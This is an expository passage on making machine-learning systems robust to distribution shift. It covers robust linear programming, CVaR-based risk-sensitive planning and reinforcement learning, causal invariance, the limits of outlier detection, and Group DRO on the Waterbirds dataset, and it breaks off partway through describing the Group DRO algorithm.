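# Robust optimisation, outlier detection, causal learning and risk-sensitive optimisation as defences against AI failure in deployment

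## Why trained systems fail in open environments, and four proposed defences

A machine-learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules that someone wrote down. Engineers collect the examples at one time and place, fit a model to them, and then use the model in another setting, such as another hospital, another road or a later year. When the new setting differs from the old one, the model can fail, and its output may show no sign of the failure.

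Four families of techniques are meant to make such failures rarer or less harmful. Robust optimisation prepares a system for a limited amount of error in its data or its model. Risk-sensitive optimisation gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Causal learning searches for relations that stay the same across settings. Outlier detection flags inputs unlike the training data so that the system can abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or act and usually hands the case to a person or a fallback routine.

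### What ordinary training guarantees

In supervised learning, the form of machine learning most at issue here, each example pairs an input $x_i$, say a photograph, with a correct label $y_i$, say "cat". A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how bad a prediction $f(x)$ is when the right answer is $y$. Ordinary training, whose technical name is empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

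$$\min_{f}\ \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

The engineer wants a low loss on future cases, since the $n$ training examples are already labelled. Let $P$ be the distribution behind the data, which describes how often each input and label occur together. The goal is a low expected loss under $P$. The average loss on the training examples estimates this expected loss, much as a poll of a thousand voters estimates the result of an election. The estimate is good if there are enough examples and the model is not so flexible that it can memorise them.

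That guarantee requires the training examples to be independent draws from the same distribution that the model will meet in use, so that $P_{\text{train}}(x,y) = P_{\text{test}}(x,y)$. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses this equation to define the absence of shift. A large, carefully collected training set does not make up for a difference between the two distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) write in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the condition "rarely holds in practice", and they mention new driving conditions, new groups of patients and differences in hospital protocol.

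Engineers usually test a model by training it on part of the data and measuring its accuracy on the rest. This catches memorisation, but a model can pass the test and still fail in use, because the test examples were collected with the same cameras and at the same hospitals as the training examples.

The objective itself also has a weakness. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that minimising average loss exploits every correlation in the training data, whether or not it will last. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company used blood from university students as its healthy comparison. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet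 without learning anything about the disease. Such features are spurious because they predict the label in training but not in some other setting.

### How the data change

Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. The standard kinds follow from the two ways of factoring a joint distribution,

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

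In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the correct label for a given input, $P(y\mid x)$, does not. A model trained on photographs of cats and dogs faces this shift when it has to classify cartoons, since a cartoon cat is still a cat. In label shift, the frequency of the labels, $P(y)$, changes, but the kind of input each label produces does not. During a flu epidemic, more of a doctor's patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as before. In concept shift, the relation between input and label, $P(y\mid x)$, changes. For example, the same soft drink has different names in different parts of the United States.

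Each kind of shift has a different remedy. *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that under covariate shift, an engineer can weight each training example by the ratio of its input's probability in use to its probability in training, and then retrain. This requires only unlabelled inputs from the new setting. Under label shift, the engineer can estimate the new label frequencies from the model's outputs on the new data and a record of which labels it tends to confuse. Under abrupt concept shift, the engineer can do little except collect new labels and train again from scratch.

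However, the engineer has to know which shift is under way, and cannot tell from the inputs alone. If everyone started calling cats dogs and dogs cats tomorrow, but the pictures stayed the same, no number of unlabelled pictures would reveal the change. Every defence has to assume something about how deployment relates to training, because it is impossible to learn a classifier that withstands shift without such an assumption.

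Deployment can itself cause a shift. If a bank learns from its model that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in trainers, and lends on that basis, applicants will soon start wearing Oxfords even though their finances haven't improved.

The corrections for covariate and label shift also assume that nothing wholly new turns up. An input with zero probability in training would need an infinite weight, and the label-shift method works only if training included every category that occurs in use. Open environments violate this assumption. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, distinguishes novel categories from novel hazards. A novel category is a kind of thing for which the system has no label, such as COVID-19 for a program that reads chest X-rays, or the Onewheel, a one-wheeled electric board, for a self-driving car. Standard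 training divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each known label, so even an input from a novel category gets a known label. Dietterich's group met this problem with a classifier for stream insects.

Dietterich defines a hazard as a region of the system's possible states that is likely to lead to harm, and a novel hazard as one the designers did not list. For example, a tyre may go flat or the power steering may fail, so that the car stops responding as the controller's model predicts. Safety engineers conventionally list the known hazards, put a margin around each, and optimise the design within the remaining region. The resulting designs are "robust yet fragile" because pressure to save cost and weight pushes them towards the edge of that region, where a small unlisted change can cause a failure. *2COOOL* (2025), a paper introducing a workshop on driving hazards outside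 the labelled set, warns that a vehicle may be "blind" to dangers absent from its training.

### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Dietterich's presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes known unknowns from unknown unknowns, which helps to sort these failures. Known unknowns are uncertain quantities that the system's model represents with a variable and a range or probability distribution for its value. Unknown unknowns are aspects of the world that the model leaves out, even if people know about them. For example, a flat tyre is an unknown unknown to a controller with no variable for tyre pressure.

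Dietterich lists operator error, badly specified goals and cyberattack as threats outside both categories and sets them aside. A car with a badly specified goal, such as reaching the airport as soon as possible, could injure pedestrians even if its model of the road were perfect.

Why not put everything into the model? Part of Dietterich's answer is that the job has no end. AI researchers speak of the qualification problem: nobody can list all the preconditions of an action. A car engine starts if there is fuel, if the battery has charge, if each component works, and also, in the field's famous example, if there is no potato in the tailpipe. The ramification problem is the same difficulty in the other direction, since nobody can list all the consequences of an action either. The rest of his answer concerns data. He summarises learning theory in a rough proportion,

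$$\text{error rate} \propto \frac{\text{model complexity}}{\text{training data size}},$$

so a model of every aspect of the world, being extremely complex, would need an extremely large body of data. He concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model.

The argument from data has weakened more than the argument from endless lists. Foundation models, which engineers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks, have greatly increased the denominator. In 2024 Dietterich drew four nested regions: the task, the "modelled universe" that the system can represent, the "known universe" of its designers, and a presumably unbounded possible universe. In a narrow system, the modelled universe is no larger than the task. For foundation models, he drew it almost as large as the known universe, but cautioned that what such models have learned may be unreliable.

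More data can therefore close most of the gap between what a system represents and what people know, but the gap between what people know and what can happen is harder to close. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025), a paper on AI in mobile networks, calls it futile to generate synthetic data for unknown unknowns. Nobody can deliberately simulate an event that nobody has thought of, but "futile" seems too strict if it means that such data are no help at all, because a model trained on a wide range of events may cope with an unforeseen one that resembles them. The qualification and ramification problems give good reason to expect endless surprises, but we can't infer from them how often surprises will come or how badly a particular system will handle them.

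Optimisation aggravates a model's errors. A planner that uses an imperfect model to compare thousands of options will tend to choose one whose value the model overstates. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) recounts how several fields independently described this sensitivity, under names that include the optimizer's curse and overfitting. Dietterich adds that the problem also arises because the optimum often lies on the boundary of the permitted region, where the model is most likely to be wrong.

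### Eight ideas and four defences

Dietterich collected eight ideas for making AI systems more robust. Ideas 1 to 4 deal with known unknowns, and ideas 5 to 8 with unknown unknowns.

1. Robust optimisation: find the solution that does best against an imagined adversary who may alter the model's parameters within a fixed budget.
2. Regularisation: penalise complicated models during training.
3. Risk-sensitive objectives: optimise the bad outcomes instead of the average, for instance through conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction of outcomes.
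4. Robust inference: reason with uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.
5. Detecting model failures: recognise inputs or changes for which the model is inadequate before acting on its output.
6. Causal models: learn what produces an outcome, since causes carry over to new situations better than correlations do.
7. Portfolios: combine several methods, so that another can succeed where one fails.
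8. Expanding the model: give the system more knowledge.

The four defences covered below are robust optimisation, risk-sensitive objectives, causal models and outlier detection, which is the main way of detecting model failures. Nearly all machine learning already uses regularisation, and for the linear support vector machine, a classic type of classifier, regularisation is mathematically equivalent to robust optimisation.

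Broader knowledge, the eighth idea, is an alternative to all four defences. In 2017 it meant knowledge bases such as CYC, Doug Lenat's decades-long attempt to write down common sense, and Dietterich warned that every added fact might be an error that inference would then spread. It now means training on as much data as engineers can find. Dietterich said in 2024 that a Onewheel would still be novel to a model trained this way, but that the model should have the features to distinguish it from every known object. Broader training may therefore also improve outlier detection.

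What a designer must know beforehand differs a good deal from one defence to another. Robust optimisation needs an uncertainty set, the range of parameter values or data distributions against which the solution must hold up. In the distributional version, training looks for the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution $Q$ in a set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

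The survey by Kuhn and colleagues describes one common choice of set, a neighbourhood of the training data with an adjustable radius. At radius zero, the set contains only the training data and the method reduces to ordinary training. Dietterich observes that solutions are often very poor when the adversary has too much freedom. The designer has to pick a size in between, and the method gives no guarantee about shifts that fall outside the set.

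A risk-sensitive objective needs a probability distribution over outcomes and a decision about how much of the bad tail to count. Royset (2022) emphasises in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* that any such distribution is an imperfect model. Many risk measures allow for some error in it. CVaR, for example, can weight a rare disaster as if it were many times more likely than the model implies, but it cannot give any weight to a disaster whose modelled probability is zero. Similarly, *Resilient Radio Access Networks* points out that an engineer can give rare events their proper weight only if the training data contain them.

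For causal learning, the designer needs data from several known environments, such as different countries or periods. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) adds that the environments must not act directly on the outcome or change the mechanism that leads from the inputs to the outcome. The method therefore cannot handle a concept shift in that mechanism. Nobody has to control how the environments differ, and the differences may result from unknown and imprecise interventions, which are the main case of interest in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015).

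Outlier detection requires no forecast of what will turn up, which makes it look the least demanding of the defences, but a detector that learns from normal data alone needs some assumption about how outliers differ from that data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that no method can learn the task for every possible combination of normal and outlying data, and they advise against expecting a detector that works everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that the task can be unlearnable even when the two kinds of data never overlap. If a minimum distance separates them, a detector can learn the task given enough normal data, but no fixed amount is enough in every case unless the normal data also lie within a region of limited size.

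| Defence | Failure it addresses | What its designer must know or assume in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Robust optimisation | Errors in the model's parameters, or a distribution shift of limited size | Which quantities or distributions can change, and how far |
| Risk-sensitive optimisation | Rare bad outcomes behind a good average | Roughly how probable the outcomes are, and what share of the worst ones to count |
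| Causal learning | Spurious features that stop predicting the label in a new environment | Which data came from which environment, and that the mechanism behind the outcome stays the same |
| Outlier detection | Novel categories and other inputs unlike the training data | That outliers look different to the system, how unusual is too unusual, and what should happen to rejected cases |

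## Planning when the numbers in the model are wrong

Robust optimisation developed in operations research, the branch of mathematics that helps people plan factories, fleets and supply chains. The field's standard tool is the linear program. A planner chooses quantities, such as tonnes of each ingredient or hours on each machine, to maximise one weighted sum of them (profit, for instance) while keeping other weighted sums within limits. The weights and limits are the data. Software solves such problems quickly even with thousands of variables, but the solution is optimal only for the exact data the planner entered.

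Dietterich points out that an optimum tends to lie on the boundary of the permitted region. If a plan left slack in every limit, the planner could extend it slightly and earn more, so the best plan reaches some of the limits. A small error in the weights can then make the plan exceed them.

In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) measured how often this happens in practice, using problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs. One of them, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 contains coefficients such as 8.598819 and 122.163055, which presumably describe some machine or industrial process, and nobody knows such quantities to six decimal places. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski took a commercial solver's optimal plan and let those coefficients vary by 0.01 per cent. In the worst case, the plan violated the constraint by 450 per cent of the required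 value. Such a small error can cause such a large violation because the constraint adds large positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. The required value is about 23, but the absolute values of the terms must add up to at least a million to produce a violation of this size.

They then ran a similar check on 90 NETLIB problems, this time with random errors of 0.01 per cent. In 13 of them, the supposedly optimal plan broke at least one constraint by more than 50 per cent. They treated simple fractions and all coefficients in equality constraints as exact, so these failures came only from errors in numbers that look like measurements.

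Robust plans that tolerate errors of 0.1 per cent, ten times larger than those in the test, were never more than 1 per cent worse on the objective. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, had already described this small loss as surprising. It makes sense, though, because a problem with a thousand variables usually has many plans almost as good as the best one, and only some of them depend on near-perfect cancellation.

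In other problems, robustness requires giving up more of the performance the model predicts. For an antenna made of 40 concentric rings, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski chose how strongly to amplify each ring to make the antenna pick up signals from a narrow band of directions and little else. Without errors in the amplification, the optimal design had a response of at most 0.018 in the unwanted directions, against roughly 1 in the wanted ones. With random errors of 0.1 per cent, the unwanted response rose to between 97 and 536 in a sample of 100 simulations, which makes the design worthless. A robust design had an unwanted response of 0.065 without errors, more than three times that of the optimal design, but the errors barely changed it.

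### An adversary with a budget

Robust optimisation treats the planner's problem as a game with two moves:

$$\max_{x}\ \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}}\ J(x; u)$$

The planner first commits to a plan $x$. An imagined adversary then looks at the plan and picks whichever data $u$ in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ make its value $J$ lowest. The planner may use only plans that satisfy the constraints for every $u$ in the set. (The same form returns later for classifiers, with an adversary who chooses among groups of examples.)

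A constraint that has to hold for every $u$ is really infinitely many constraints, which sounds hopeless for a computer. But only the worst $u$ matters, and for simple sets there is a formula for it. Suppose that a constraint requires $a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n \le b$, and that each coefficient $a_j$ may be off by up to $\delta_j$. The adversary raises the coefficient of every positive quantity and lowers that of every negative one, so the plan survives exactly when

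$$a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n + \delta_1|x_1| + \dots + \delta_n|x_n| \le b.$$

This is still a linear program after a small reformulation. A. L. Soyster studied this version in 1973. Its weakness is that the plan must work even if every error takes its worst value at once.

For example, suppose a plane can carry 1,000 kg, and the load consists of ten goods in equal amounts whose true weights may be up to 5 per cent above their labels. A planner who trusts the labels loads 100 kg of each. If all ten labels may be wrong together, the planner can load only about 95 kg of each, or 952 kg in total by the labels. *The Price of Robustness* (2004), by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, proposes a budget instead, under which the adversary may change at most $\Gamma$ coefficients in any one constraint. With $\Gamma = 2$, so that at most two labels are wrong, the plane can carry 990 kg by the labels. Setting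 $\Gamma = 0$ gives the ordinary optimum, and $\Gamma = 10$ gives the fully pessimistic plan. The "price" is the value that the planner gives up as $\Gamma$ rises. Dietterich describes a variant in which the budget $B$ limits the total size of the errors, and suggests solving the problem for various values of $B$ to see how much value the planner gives up at each level of protection.

If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski require the constraint to hold with a margin of $\Omega$ standard deviations of its total error. For normally distributed errors, $\Omega = 5.24$ brings the chance of a violation below one in a million. In the antenna problem, this approach produced the design with an unwanted response of 0.065, whereas preparing for every error at its worst gave 0.110. They built both designs for errors of 0.1 per cent, and both still worked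 at 2 per cent.

However, they recommend the statistical margin only where there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and extreme ones are very rare. A miscalibrated scale would make all ten cargo labels wrong in the same direction. A $\Gamma$ of 2 would not cover that, and a margin that assumes independent errors might not either.

### The average of the worst trips

A linear program fixes every decision at once, but a robot or a car makes decisions in sequence, and the result of each one is partly random. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the world is in some state, such as the car's position on a map. The car takes an action, which moves it to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action, and it receives a reward, which may be negative. A policy is a rule for choosing the action. Planning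 usually means searching for the policy with the highest average total reward. The transition probabilities used in that search are among the numbers that may be wrong.

A policy can do well on average and still often end in disaster. Dietterich mentions conservation policies whose expected reward might be good even though the species goes extinct a quarter of the time.

CVaR, the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, makes such disasters count. For a cost $Z$, its formula is

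$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{w}\left\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - w,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

The best $w$ is the threshold that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest, and the second term adds the average amount by which the bad outcomes exceed that threshold. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst possible outcome. If $Z$ is a reward rather than a cost, the bad outcomes are the low ones, and the planner maximises CVaR instead of minimising it.

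A driver has two ways to get to work. Route A always takes 20 minutes. Route B takes 10 minutes with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 there is a jam and it takes 60. The average for B is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 60 = 15$ minutes, so an ordinary planner chooses B.

Now take only the worst half of the trips, so that $\alpha = 0.5$. On route B, this half contains all the jams, which are 0.1 of all trips, and another 0.4 on a clear road. Their average is

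$$\frac{0.1 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 10}{0.5} = 20,$$

the same as for A. In the worst tenth, every trip on B meets a jam, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ route B scores 60 and route A still scores 20. A planner who uses CVaR therefore takes B if $\alpha$ is above 0.5 and A if it is below.

Value at risk, an older measure, is just the threshold, and it would mislead this driver. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the threshold for B is 10 minutes, because at least 80 per cent of trips take no longer than that. Value at risk makes B look twice as fast as A, although the worst fifth of trips on B average 35 minutes.

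### Risk aversion as protection against a wrong model

The choice of $\alpha$ can reflect taste, since some drivers mind a late arrival more than others. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that $\alpha$ also has a precise meaning in terms of errors in the model.

They imagine an adversary who may multiply each transition probability in the MDP by some factor. The altered probabilities must still add up to 1, and the product of the factors along any possible trip must not exceed a budget $\eta$. Writing $\delta$ for the adversary's factors, the theorem is

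$$\text{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(Z) = \sup_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta}[Z].$$

The highest average cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the cost in the original model, with $\alpha = 1/\eta$, so the policy with the lowest CVaR is also the best policy against this adversary.

The proof starts with the probability of a whole trip, which is the product of its transition probabilities. The adversary's changes multiply this probability by the product of the factors, so the adversary can only reweight trips, by at most $\eta$ each, while the total probability stays at 1. To maximise the average cost, the adversary gives the full weight $\eta$ to the most expensive trips until they cover a fraction $1/\eta$ of the original probability, and gives every other trip a weight of zero. The result is the average cost of the worst $1/\eta$ of trips, which is the definition of CVaR. The equality always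 holds only if the adversary can choose each factor based on the whole trip so far. An adversary who sees only the present state sometimes cannot raise the average cost as much.

The theorem holds for the driver's two routes. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the adversary may double the probability of a jam to 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for a clear road. The average is then $0.2 \times 60 + 0.8 \times 10 = 20$ minutes, as before. Route A has only one outcome, so the adversary has no probability to shift, and the route's average stays at 20 minutes throughout.

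| α | Largest factor (1/α) | Probability of a jam after the change | Average time on B, in minutes | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 15 | B |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 20 | Tie |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.4 | 30 | A |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 60 | A |

This gives the driver a basis for choosing $\alpha$. A driver who thinks jams could be more than twice as common as the traffic data imply should choose an $\alpha$ below 0.5, and so take A.

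The budget applies to the whole trip, which keeps the worst case from becoming absurd, much as $\Gamma$ does in a linear program. Suppose a road has two stretches, each with a 0.1 probability of a jam, and $\eta = 10$. The adversary can make a jam certain on the first stretch, but then has no budget left to make one more likely on the second. If the budget were renewed at every step, the adversary could make both jams certain, although the model gives that combination a probability of 0.01. Chow and colleagues describe such step-by-step versions as very conservative.

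They also ran an experiment in which a simulated vehicle crossed a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move carried a penalty of 1 for fuel. Hitting an obstacle carried a penalty of 40 and ended the run. With probability 0.05, a move took the vehicle to a random neighbouring cell. From an accurate map, they computed one policy for the ordinary average ($\alpha = 1$) and a cautious one for $\alpha = 0.11$, which corresponds to a budget of about 9. Then they made the map wrong by giving each obstacle an even chance of shifting by one cell, and ran each policy 400 times, 20 on each of 20 altered maps.

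The ordinary policy failed in more than 120 runs, or over 30 per cent, while the cautious policy failed in 5, or 1.25 per cent. On successful runs, the cautious policy had an average cost of 18.878, about 4 per cent more than the ordinary policy's 18.137. The difference in the number of moves must have been larger than 4 per cent, because the calculation discounts each later move by a further 5 per cent. Without that discount, costs around 18 would not be possible, since the start and the destination were 48 cells apart.

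The theorem does not fully explain the fall in failures. When an obstacle shifts into a cell that was free on the map, the probability of a collision on entering that cell rises from 0 to 1. Multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0, so the adversary in the theorem could not have made this change. The cautious policy presumably did well because it kept away from obstacles in case a move went astray, which also helps when obstacles are not quite where the map shows them.

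In their 2015 paper, Chow and colleagues wrongly claimed that their algorithm would approach the best policy for every $\alpha$ at once if it divided the risk levels finely enough. The algorithm uses dynamic programming, which solves a long problem one step at a time, and it tracks how much of the risk budget remains at each state. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) refuted the claim in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* with an example that needs only one decision. A fair coin puts the agent in one of two situations. In the first, the agent can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it receives 10. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the best policy declines the gamble and has a CVaR of 0, while accepting the gamble gives −14. The algorithm calculates 4, which no policy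 can achieve.

The error is that the calculation lets the planner choose an action after the adversary has divided the budget between the two situations, whereas a real planner has to commit first. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) then found an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal at every risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. Algorithms that track the cost so far, instead of the remaining budget, do not have this flaw. The equivalence theorem is also unaffected, as are the failure counts, which come from running the policies and do not depend on whether they were optimal.

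### The closed bridge

Suppose that route A crosses a bridge, and that the driver's model assigns zero probability to the bridge being closed. The adversary cannot close it because, as Godbout and Durand note, the factors affect only events that already have some probability. Even in the limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the formula of Chow and colleagues picks the worst next state only from those that have nonzero probability in the model. A driver could therefore plan for the "worst case" and still arrive at a closed bridge without an alternative.

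Adding the closure to the model with a small probability helps little unless $\alpha$ is very small. Suppose the bridge is closed on one trip in 10,000, and the detour brings the journey to 300 minutes. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the adversary can make a closure ten times as likely, which adds only about 17 seconds to the score of route A. When $\alpha$ is below about 0.0007, the planner switches back to route B, because a jam is not as bad as a closed bridge.

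When $\alpha$ is very small, though, the plan depends on the least reliable numbers in the model. Here, it depends on whether the true frequency of closures is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, and few drivers would know which.

An uncertainty set can be more flexible, because it can allow a probability to rise from zero by a fixed amount, but the planner still has to think of the closure first.

### Learning from the worst runs

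The planner in the examples so far has a model with explicit probabilities. A reinforcement learning system instead improves its policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A common way to optimise CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them, and adjust the policy to do better in those.

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) points out that at $\alpha = 0.05$ the method discards 95 per cent of all episodes, so it needs many more of them than ordinary training does. A planner who set $\alpha$ to 0.0001 to focus on the bridge closure would discard 9,999 of every 10,000 episodes.

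Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, found a second problem, which they call "blindness to success". They demonstrated it in a simulated maze, where the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to a maximum of 32. The short way leads through a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points, and the short way has the higher average score. The long way avoids the guard and is better for CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$.

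The standard CVaR method failed to learn the long way, even though the agent sometimes took it in as many as half of the episodes in a training batch. The method learns only from the worst 5 per cent of episodes, and these never included one in which the agent took the long way. In most batches, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes, and they all scored −32. Identical scores give no basis for favouring any action, so the method leaves the policy unchanged.

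Greenberg and colleagues also proved that larger batches and more patience are unlikely to help. Suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of a policy's episodes share the same lowest score, with $\beta$ larger than $\alpha$. The probability that the standard method gets past this within $n$ updates, each based on $N$ episodes, is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta - \alpha)^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.25$ and 400 episodes per update, the probability of escape within a million updates is below one in ten million.

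Their remedy, an algorithm called CeSoR, is based on the observation that an episode can go badly because of bad conditions or bad decisions. A cautious agent should prepare for bad conditions but learn from good decisions. CeSoR therefore begins training at $\alpha = 1$, so that the agent also learns from successful episodes, and gradually lowers $\alpha$ to its target. Meanwhile, a separate sampler learns which conditions lead to low scores, such as a guard who appears more often or charges more, and produces more episodes under those conditions. CeSoR gives these episodes less weight to correct for how often they are sampled.

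The agent learned the long way through the maze only with the complete algorithm. With the gradual change in $\alpha$ alone, it learned the short way, because early training favours the route with the better average. With the sampler alone, it still failed to find the long way.

In a second test, a car had to follow another car that drove erratically and occasionally braked hard. CeSoR reduced the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of episodes by 28 per cent compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method was designed to optimise this measure, but it did worse on it than a method that ignored risk.

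CeSoR requires some control over the training conditions, and someone has to specify which ones the sampler may vary. This is easy in a simulated maze where the condition is a guard's fee. For a car on public roads, someone again has to list the hazards, and the sampler won't deliberately increase the frequency of a hazard missing from the list.

Later work tries to use more of the data without such control. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines a risk-neutral policy with a risk-averse one. Mead and colleagues object that this helps most when the two policies would act alike in much of the environment, which is not true in general. They also criticise the gradual change in $\alpha$, because training may get stuck at the risk-neutral policy if the risk-averse one is very different.

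Their own method keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. They proved that with the right cap, the policy with the best capped average also has the best CVaR. In the driver's problem, travel time is a cost, so the cap becomes a floor, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ the right floor is 20 minutes. A 10-minute trip then counts as 20, so route B's average over all trips is $0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 60 = 24$ minutes, which is worse than route A's. The right cap depends on the best policy, which is unknown at the start, so the method estimates the cap during training. In their experiments, capping outperformed the standard CVaR methods.

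*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) uses the fact that CVaR is an average of quantiles over the bad tail. It adds a term that improves a quantile directly, and successful episodes contribute to that term. The scarcity of bad outcomes also matters when engineers fine-tune language models with CVaR.

### What caution costs

Even a planner that optimised CVaR perfectly would usually get a lower average reward. In an illustration by Dietterich, the policy with the best CVaR raises the average of the worst tenth of outcomes from 3.06 to 3.94, but loses a significant share of the highest rewards.

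The conflict is sharper in a betting game that Mead and colleagues use as a test. The player starts with 16 tokens and bets six times, with an 80 per cent chance of doubling each stake. Betting everything every time gives the highest average, about 268 tokens. However, the player ends with 1,024 tokens in 26 per cent of games and loses everything in the other 74 per cent, which includes all of the worst fifth. A player who cares about that fifth has to bet less and accept a lower average.

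Some of the apparent drawback of caution comes from poor optimisation, however. In a third test by Greenberg and colleagues, the agent had to rent enough servers to handle sudden peaks in demand without paying for too many idle ones. The risk-neutral policy kept four servers running by default and coped badly with peaks. The standard CVaR method kept eight running at all times. CeSoR learned to keep five and add more when a peak arrived. This gave better results than the standard method in the worst cases and a smaller loss on average. The standard method therefore kept three extra servers mostly because it failed to find this better policy.

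The driver has no third route, so that kind of improvement isn't available. If the model is right, A takes 5 minutes longer than B on average. If jams are three times as common as the model implies, B takes 25 minutes on average and A is 5 minutes faster. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ puts the break-even point at twice the modelled frequency, but the driver still has to judge how wrong the traffic data could be.

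## Training a bird classifier for its worst-off group

The driver's imagined adversary altered a table of probabilities. An image classifier has no such table, so its adversary instead changes how often each kind of example appears, and engineers can train the classifier to perform well on the worst mix. Researchers often test this idea on photographs of birds.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset. They cut birds out of existing photographs, using outlines supplied with the collection, and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds show water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the training images, 95 per cent of the birds of each type appear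 on the matching background. The classifier has to name the type of bird, so the background is a spurious feature.

Bird type and background together define four groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists their sizes. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. Only 184 show landbirds on water, and only 56 show waterbirds on land. A program that used only the background would get 95 per cent of these images right and every image in the two rare groups wrong.

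Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, on this data. With ordinary training, its average accuracy on new images was 97.3 per cent, but its accuracy on the group it handled worst, called worst-group accuracy, was only 60.0 per cent. The average stayed high because it weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 per cent of that set, so getting 40 per cent of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

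### An adversary who chooses among groups

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model against the worst distribution in an uncertainty set, which may be an implausible one if the set is large. Group DRO restricts the adversary. It may change how common each group is, but not what the examples within a group look like. If $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, $P_g$ for the distribution of examples in group $g$, and $q_g$ for the share the adversary gives to that group, the objective is

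$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))] \;=\; \min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))].$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. On Waterbirds, the network has to perform well even if every image shows a gull in a forest.

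An earlier algorithm simply trained on the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. Theirs moves the weights gradually:

1. Give every group a starting weight, for example 0.25 each.
2. Pick a group at random, draw a training example from it, and compute the network's loss $\ell$ on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
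4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.
5. Return to step 2.

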